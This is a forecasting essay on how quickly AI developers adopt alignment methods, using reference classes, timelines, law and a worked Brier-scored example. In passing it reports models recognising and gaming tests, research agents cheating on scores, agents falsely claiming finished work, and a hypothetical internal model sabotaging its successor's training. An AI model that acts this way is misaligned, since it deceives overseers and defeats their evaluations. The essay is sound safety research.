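Gathering evidence could take longer as models improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. A method might appear to work because the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

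Rare failures create a statistical problem as well. The forecast question starts the lag when a method has cut a misbehaviour by at least half. If the misbehaviour occurs in a small share p of runs, a researcher needs about

47 ÷ p

runs with the method, and the same number without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving at the usual 5% significance level. For a failure in 1% of runs, that is 4,700 runs on each side. For a failure in one run in 10,000, it is 470,000.

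These numbers are manageable when tests are short, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each run takes two days and a developer can do 1,000 at once, testing a method against the 1% failure would take 19 days, and testing it against the rarer one would take more than five years. Developers would need a shortcut, such as building situations that provoke the failure more often. They would then have to show that a method that works in those situations also works in ordinary use.

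A quick test can also miss damage to a model's other skills. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They used only 200 to 300 questions for each skill, so a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Scores on the instruction test fell for all ten of their best methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. A company would want to know whether losses of that size were real before changing a model that millions of people use.

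Retraining adds further time. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead added the time needed to train a new model with each improved algorithm to their model of AI progress, which made their forecast of progress somewhat slower. An alignment method that alters training also has to wait for a new model to be trained, even if AI agents invent the method quickly.

### Has adoption become faster?

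A general trend toward faster adoption would be another reason to forecast shorter lags than those of past technologies. Comin and Hobijn found such a trend, and AI seems to continue it. Appel and colleagues note that 40% of American employees reported using AI at work in 2025, up from 20% two years earlier. By contrast, they write, electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and the personal computer took 20 years to reach most American homes. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, although adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

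The choice of products explains part of the contrast. Electricity required power lines, and a personal computer was a large expense for a household. A chatbot is often free and, thanks to those earlier technologies, runs on devices people already own. The comparisons also use different thresholds for adoption, such as a share of employees for AI and a majority of homes for computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that generative AI reached 40% of American adults in two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but argues that AI's adoption may have been much slower by some measures, such as hours of use.

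Comparing similar products within one industry removes some of these differences. Front airbags went on sale in model year 1984 and rear cameras in 2002, and both took 17 years to become standard on nearly all new models. Across industries, newer safety technologies don't always spread faster than older ones. Tamper-resistant packaging took under 17 months to spread in the early 1980s, while signed domain names, a later technology, are still rare. A forecaster therefore has little reason to assume a shorter adoption lag just because a safety technology is newer.

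Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Knight essay, expect slow adoption to remain normal wherever errors have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which wouldn't have happened yet in cases where the hospital needed the warning.

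Narayanan and Kapoor's other main example compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve by acting and learning from the data they collect. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while driverless cars needed more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let them make millions of mistakes on public roads. Regulators impose further limits, and they think governments can and should add more as AI enters new high-risk areas.

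Appel and colleagues emphasize that AI is easy to adopt because it works on existing digital equipment, people can use it by typing or speaking, and the models keep improving. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software handed over tasks with little back-and-forth in 77% of uses. But they also found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right information, so some firms may first have to reorganize their data and working practices at considerable cost. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar explanation for why factories took decades to benefit from electricity.

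Most of this debate concerns customers adopting AI, not developers adopting safety methods. The sepsis tool is still relevant because a developer may also doubt that a method that passed its inventor's tests will work elsewhere. Rapid uptake by customers could even lengthen the adoption lag for safety methods, since a developer with more revenue has more to lose from a change that makes its model worse.

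### When AI agents invent the methods

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment gives some idea of how fast alignment research could become. Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each work on one failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and revealing private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

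The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The gains also appeared on a test that the agents had not been trying to improve, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and probably includes some luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's other abilities scored above zero. For the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

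A separate trial more closely resembled the work of adopting an alignment method. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

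These methods work only on failures that someone can already measure, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by retraining the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A company that uses such agents needs people or other systems to check their work.

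If AI agents needed a week for the research that took 12 months in the earlier example, and developers still took 18 months to adopt the method, adoption would account for almost all of the delay. Doubling the speed of research again would save three or four days, while cutting the adoption lag by a third would save six months.

Faster invention could even make the lag longer. Suppose agents produce 100 promising methods a month and a developer's staff can test ten of them thoroughly. A good method might then go untested for months because nobody has noticed it. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper explaining its method before training began, partly so that people could understand and check the results, but people still need time to read the papers.

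AI agents could also speed up adoption by running the tests and writing the code that puts a method into a developer's training system. Agents inside the company would speed it up most, since they could work directly on the next model, as Sonnet 5 did. An outside team would still have to persuade the developer to try its method, and might compete with hundreds of suggestions from the developer's own agents.

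### The length of a rapid-progress period

Adoption will be most urgent if AI starts to speed up its own development. Forecasters often measure this period from the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's programming, to an AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of about 15 months. The AI Futures Project uses 18 months in a worked example but stresses that this figure is highly uncertain.

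Readers can easily misjudge the length of this rapid period by subtracting one published median date from the other. Lifland's median dates for the two milestones were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but the median length was only 15 months. To see how this can happen, suppose three futures are equally likely. The automated coder arrives after 1, 4 or 10 years, and the rapid period then lasts 6, 1 or 1 years, respectively. The median length is one year. But the later milestone arrives after 7, 5 or 11 years, so its median is 7 years, three years after the automated coder's median of 4.

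These forecasts have long upper tails. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from the automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three, which leaves a 40% chance of three years or more. If a method is proven on the day the automated coder arrives, and its users need it before superintelligence, these figures give the following chances.

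| Adoption lag | Where the lag comes from | Chance that the method is in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Developers' median time to first use | Above 70% |
| 12 months | Constitutional AI's lag to a second developer | 70% |
| 27 months | Braking lag in product generations | Between 40% and 70% |
| 108 months | Braking lag in calendar years | Below 40% |

The method is less likely to be adopted in time if it has to be in place when AI first matches top experts. On Lifland's 15-month median, a method with a 12-month adoption lag would have only slightly better than even odds of meeting that deadline.

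Other forecasts allow much more time. Davidson's older *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 30% chance that AI will take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of AI research to being able to do all of it, and a 70% chance that this will take less than ten. Its earlier starting point explains some of the difference. Halstead, by contrast, argues in the August update that automated chip research and production would make periods of more than five years quite unlikely. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of simulations to allow for unknown bottlenecks.

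The update's forecasts assume that developers move as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would give safety methods more time. It is also unclear whether the acceleration has started. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested faster growth since its Mythos models, while independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

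Extra time helps only if developers use the results of research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds a 12-month extension to an 18-month period, leaving 30 months to make a very capable model safe enough to meet a monthly limit on risk. Gan takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, so the paper isn't independent evidence for it. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, the necessary research would take at least 17.2 months, so the target can't be met in 30 months if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

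In Gan's basic model, knowledge reduces the danger as soon as researchers produce it, with no adoption lag. If developers needed six months to apply each result, only the first 24 months of research would help by the deadline, and the minimum productivity would rise from 57% to 72% of Gan's assumption. An adoption lag also does more harm early in the period, because a method that is already in use protects against the dangers of every later model.

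Forecasters should also watch models that companies haven't released. When progress is rapid, a company might use its best model for research long before selling it. During that time, a misaligned model could do harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The forecast question measures adoption by public release, so it would need a companion question about the models a company uses internally.

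### What the law requires

A mandate could shorten decision time, but current AI laws mostly require developers to manage risks and disclose what they are doing. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. California's Senate Bill 53, besides its rule on safety frameworks, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

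Neither law names an alignment method that a developer must use. The EU law could come close to requiring a particular test, because evaluations under it must reflect the state of the art. If experts came to regard a test for hidden misbehaviour as standard, a developer might struggle to justify leaving it out. Training methods are less likely to become compulsory this way, since a developer can choose among several ways to reduce a risk.

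California's law requires a developer that writes a method into its framework to either follow through or publish a revised framework with its reasons. This gives companies some incentive to describe their methods vaguely, which makes it harder to predict from the frameworks what they will adopt.

Some proposals would put more direct pressure on developers. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could cap the risk each company creates, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company above the cap would have to slow down or find methods that lowered its risk, even expensive ones. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the judgments would be subjective and that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. It also suggests requiring companies to spend perhaps 25% of their computing power on safety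 research that they publish, which would produce more methods but wouldn't require anyone to use them.

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require more disclosure about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research and how they intend their models to behave. It also warns that a visible disaster could lead to hasty and badly designed laws. Past emergency rules worked fastest when a remedy was ready, so an emergency AI law would probably do much more to speed up the adoption of a method that developers had already tested on their largest models than of one that had worked only on small ones.

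## A worked forecast and how to score it

Suppose a university team publishes a new training method on December 15, 2026, meant to stop AI agents from sometimes reporting that they have finished work when they haven't. The team has a model report on each piece of work twice, once with a notice that someone will check the report and once without, and rewards the model when the two reports agree. In tests on a public model, false reports fall by half and the coding score drops by one point. The method is hypothetical, but a forecaster could use the steps below to estimate the chance that a frontier developer will adopt a real one within 24 months.

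### Writing the question

"Adopt" is too vague a word for the question. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart.

Anthropic's training on documents about good AI behaviour led to a real dispute of this kind. The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* celebrated Anthropic's use of such training, which its author had promoted for a couple of years. A commenter objected that Anthropic had not described any change to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Another participant conceded that "midtrained" might be more accurate, because Anthropic used the documents after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. If two forecasters had taken opposite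 sides of a bet on whether Anthropic would adopt "alignment pretraining", both could have claimed to win.

The wording below is meant to prevent such arguments. It names five developers, including Meta, which launched models in October 2026 that it says can compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

> Will Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI state publicly, between December 15, 2026 and December 15, 2028, that it trained a flagship model with method M? M is any procedure, whatever the company calls it, that (a) has a language model report on the same work with and without a notice that someone will check the report, and (b) rewards the model during training when the two reports agree. A flagship is a model the company described at its release as its most capable one available to customers or the public. Use at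 any stage of training counts, but tests, filters and experiments on unreleased models do not. The statement can be a document from the company or a signed or recorded remark by an employee. It must describe both (a) and (b), or cite the December 2026 paper as the method used. Saying that the training was "inspired by" the paper is not enough. If another company takes over one of the five, the new owner's statements count too. If no such statement appears by the deadline, the answer is no, even if later evidence shows that a company was using M.

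The forecasting site Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, recommends testing such wording by asking whether someone who sees the future could say definitively if the event happened. The site also advises writers to name fallback sources. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about a North Korean missile launch that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch took place, but the department never confirmed it, so the answer was "no".

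The question about M has the same weakness. If a developer first uses M in the autumn of 2028 and takes as long to disclose it as Anthropic did with its training for Claude Opus 4.5, the answer will be "no". This can happen because the question is designed so that a stranger can settle it from public documents. The forecast is therefore for disclosed adoption.

### Combining the classes

The forecaster has three reference classes: AI methods, software security and physical industries. A weighted average combines them:

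forecast = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each p is the chance of adoption within 24 months in one class, and the weights w add up to 1. With invented chances of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.02 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the forecast is

0.7 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.27

Weighting the reference classes equally gives 0.16. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) also used several reference classes to forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* pointed out that Davidson's result depends mostly on the starting probability and the reference classes used to set it.

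We can now replace the invented chances with estimates from real cases. Five training methods have a known first use by one of the five developers.

| Method | First public evidence | Months to a flagship model or a public statement | Within 24 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | September 2020 | 27 | No |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | 3 | Yes |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | 14 | Yes |
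| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | 13 at most | Yes |
| Training on documents about good AI behaviour | February 2023 | 39 | No |

Direct preference optimization took 14 months by this measure, until July 2024, when Meta released a flagship model trained with it, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Earlier uses don't count because Mistral isn't one of the five and Meta's April 2024 models were not its largest. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites Anthropic risk reports that describe the use of inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6.

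The last row measures the lag from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which the forum post calls the seminal paper. Someone who thinks Anthropic's version is closer to a 2025 follow-up would measure from that paper instead, get a lag of under 17 months, and change the answer to "yes".

Three of the five methods, or 60%, met the deadline. But the list contains only adopted methods, so the forecaster has to multiply 60% by the chance that a developer ever adopts a method like M. There are no good data on that chance. Few methods from university papers are known to have reached a frontier model, which suggests it is low. In Huitema's random sample of internet specifications, nine of 20 reached medium or high use, but those had already passed a long review. I guessed one in three, between a low figure and Huitema's 45%, which makes the estimate for AI methods 0.6 × 1/3,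 or 0.20.

The other two classes need the same correction. In software security, major vendors began using encrypted web connections and control-flow integrity within about a year of a practical version. Post-quantum encryption took four years and checking signed domain names took up to ten, so both count as misses. The hit rate is two out of four, and multiplying it by one third gives 0.17.

Most of the physical cases have a date for general use but not for first use after proof. Tamper-resistant packaging met a 24-month limit. Positive train control missed it, taking about 12 years. The ground proximity warning system also counts as a miss, because the only date available is the government order, about seven years after the system was developed. One of the three cases therefore met the limit, and multiplying that rate by one third gives 0.11.

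| Class | Chance within 24 months | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI methods | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| Software security | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| Physical industries | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Forecast | | | 0.18 |

AI methods get most of the weight because the adopters are the same companies. Equal weights would give a forecast of 0.16, so the choice of weights hardly matters. Measuring the physical cases in product generations instead of years could add 0.02 at most. The guess of one in three matters far more, since halving it would halve the forecast to 0.09. Changing the answer in the last row of the methods table would raise the forecast to 0.23. A survival estimate could replace the guess only if someone had a list of methods that included the unused ones.

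### Adjusting for the particular method

The forecaster can now adjust for what is special about M. This is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A chance of 0.18 is odds of about 0.22. Multiplying odds by a factor never pushes a probability above 1, whereas adding percentage points could.

The factors below are judgments. The limits stop a good story from moving the forecast too far.

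| Particular | Limits on the factor | Factor for M | Forecast afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in model performance | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Ease of adding to existing training | 0.5 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Inside advocate | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Recent public failure | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Mandate | 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.14 |

The first factor is below 1 because M lowers the coding score by a point and developers compete on coding. It should not be close to zero even for a method with large drawbacks, because Anthropic accepted 23.7% more computation for its first constitutional classifiers.

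Ease of use gets a separate factor because *Alignment Pretraining* treats complexity and lost ability as two parts of the safety tax. Meta's report says the company chose a relatively simple procedure because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale. Alibaba's Qwen 2 team used the same approach, and Raschka also attributes the approach's popularity to its ease of use. M adds only a second report and one more reward to training that developers already do. The factor is no higher than 2 because simplicity may not have been the only reason for Meta's choice. Interconnects' *Frontier model post-training* quotes a Llama 3 team member who said the simple procedure also performed best.

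M has nobody inside a developer to argue for it when the company plans its next model. The factor for having such an advocate stays close to 1 because in at least three of the five AI cases some of the inventors already worked at the company that first used the method.

A public failure can make a company look for a remedy. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 models were the first that the company checked for misaligned behaviour during training. Anthropic changed its training within about six months of the blackmail tests, but it developed its own remedies, so a failure helps the company's researchers more than it helps an outside team. The factor should be above 1 only if there has been a failure that the method would have prevented, and this example assumes there hasn't.

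The factor for a mandate is also 1, because neither California's law nor the EU's specifies a training method. Even a new law might not bring adoption within 24 months, since railroads took longer than that to adopt positive train control after it became mandatory.

The product of all five factors should stay between ¼ and 4, which keeps this forecast between 0.05 and 0.47. One reason for this caution is that Green and Armstrong's experts were right less often when they overrode their own analogies.

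Before applying an adjustment, the forecaster should also check whether the reference class already reflects it. Suppose someone kept only direct preference optimization and inoculation prompting in the AI class because both are simple, and then multiplied the odds by 1.5 for simplicity. This would count simplicity twice. A forecaster who gave tamper-resistant packaging a large weight should not add the full adjustment for a public failure, because the Tylenol deaths are already part of the reason that packaging was adopted quickly.

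### Four developers out of five

A funder who worries about the least careful developers could ask the harder question of whether at least four of the five will make such a statement within 24 months.

Evidence that persuades one developer is likely to impress the others too, so treating the developers as independent makes adoption by several of them look absurdly unlikely. If each had the same separate chance of adopting M, and the chance of at least one adopting it was 0.14, each developer's chance would be about 3%. The chance that four or more adopted it would then be about four in a million.

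It is better to estimate how often a first adopter leads to three more. Constitutional AI and direct preference optimization both had a first adopter among the five within 24 months, and neither had four known adopters by then. Inoculation prompting is too recent to count. With a record of zero out of two, a common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.25

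The forecast is then 0.14 × 0.25, or about 0.035. Rounding down to 0.03 seems sensible, because four companies would all have to disclose what they did.

Other developers may also test a method and decide against it. OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on documents about aligned AI, imitating the way it trains its products. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the model behaved better on tests close to the documents, but did no better on tests of agents than a model without the extra training. In ordinary chat, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI. OpenAI remains interested in other versions, but this result would not have encouraged it to copy Anthropic.

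### Meeting a deadline 36 months away

So far M has been a finished method. Now suppose a team is still working on a similar method that developers will need in 36 months.

The five AI cases give a rough idea of how the chance of adoption grows with time. Developers had adopted two of the five methods by 12 months, three by 24 months and four by 30 months. The 12-month count assumes that inoculation prompting, which took at most 13 months, was adopted within 12. Scaling these counts to match a 24-month forecast of 0.14 gives 0.09 for 12 months and 0.19 for 30 months. The chances of each research time below are invented.

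| Research time | Chance | Months left for adoption | Chance of adoption in that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 30 | 0.19 | 0.037 |
| 12 months | 40% | 24 | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| 24 months | 20% | 12 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| No working method within 36 months | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.11 |

The method therefore has about an 11% chance of being in time. The true chance may be a little higher, because a company that uses the method secretly still gets its protection.

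AI agents like those Anthropic tested in August 2026 might greatly shorten the research. But even if they finished a working method on the first day, the overall chance would rise only to 0.19. Doubling the chance of adoption at every point, with research as slow as before, would raise the overall chance to 0.22. On these numbers, a funder would do slightly better to persuade developers than to speed up the research, but the numbers are too rough to decide between the two if one costs much less than the other.

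### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The first forecast above, 0.27, scores 0.53 if a developer adopts the method and 0.07 if none does. The adjusted forecast, 0.14, scores 0.74 and 0.02 in those two cases. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

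The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is 0.27, a forecaster who gives 0.27 expects an average score of 0.197. Exaggerating the chance to 0.50 worsens the expected score to 0.25, and understating it as 0.10 worsens it to 0.226. Honesty is no longer always the best strategy when there is a prize for the best score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that people just behind the leader then do better to gamble on extreme forecasts near the end. A funder who pays forecasters for accuracy should increase the payment in proportion to the improvement in the score.

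Readers need to know which version of the score a forecaster used. MacKay puts a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 0.27 would score 1.07 if the event happened and 0.15 if it didn't.

The Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If four of the five developers adopt M, a forecast of 0.03 scores 0.94 and one of 0.003 scores 0.99, although the second forecaster thought the event ten times less likely. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at −3.5 and −5.8. A forecast of zero would score minus infinity.

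### How many forecasts are enough

You can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's skill from one score. If no one adopts M, a forecast of 0.01 will score better than one of 0.14, even if 0.14 was the better estimate.

MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always off by 10 percentage points, on questions whose true probability is about 50%. Over 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning, which falls to 2% over 400. When two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by about 10 points, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average scores over 100 questions is fairly good evidence of a difference in skill. MacKay won a forecasting tournament at the University of York, covering 64 World Cup matches, by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

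*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, had similarly discouraging results. A standard test on 100 questions detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In tournaments of 50 questions, a forecaster whose estimates were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one about 24% of the time.

We can also use MacKay's formula to estimate how many questions it would take to find out whether adjustments like those for M help. Suppose one forecaster always gives the class average, while another makes adjustments of 10 points that are exactly right. For events with a true chance near 0.14, the second forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 190 questions. The adjustments for M changed the forecast by only about four points, and it would take around 1,000 questions to show that changes of that size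 help.

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Asking about each of the five developers separately gives five questions per method, but if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the five provide only as much information as about 1.7 independent questions. A hundred methods would then provide as much as about 170. Few forecasters will follow that many methods for two years each, so early scores are mainly useful for catching large errors, such as giving a 60% probability to events that almost never happen.

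Forecasters should all answer the same questions, and the plain class average should be scored as one of the forecasts. MacKay warns that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. For example, someone who forecasts only obscure methods can get an excellent score by always answering 2%.

### When to revise early

The forecast should fall as time passes without an announcement. If no developer has announced the use of M after 12 months, the chance that one will in the remaining 12 is about 0.05, down from 0.14 for the full 24 months, because two-thirds of the adoptions expected within 24 months should already have happened.

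A successful test of the method by one of the five developers on its own large model would justify raising the forecast at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a test becomes public before 60% of adoptions and in 10% of cases where no adoption follows. The news would then multiply the odds of adoption by six, raising a forecast of 0.14 to 0.49. Use by a smaller company would be weaker evidence, but Mistral did use direct preference optimization before Meta. The forecaster should also revisit the forecast if one of the method's inventors joins a developer, or if a model's false reports cause a scandal.

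A failed test on a large model or the discovery of a weakness should lower the forecast. Inoculation prompting has a weakness because the instruction used in training is ordinary English, so a user can type it and bring the bad behaviour back. Africa and Holmes found that this made 12–32% of answers misaligned in most of their main tests, even with an improved version of the method. They replaced the instruction with a new token that users can't type, which cut the figure to 8% at most, but their version failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment. Anthropic had already used the original method, so these results can't change the forecast of first use, but they make it less certain that developers will keep using the method in its present form.

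A forecaster who revises a forecast should keep the old one and score it too. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* averages the Brier score over every day that a question is open. If a forecaster holds the probability of adoption at 0.14 for the first year and 0.49 for the second, and a developer announces adoption on the last day, the average is 0.50. Keeping the forecast at 0.14 would have scored 0.74, so the revision improves the score, but the first year's error still counts toward the average.
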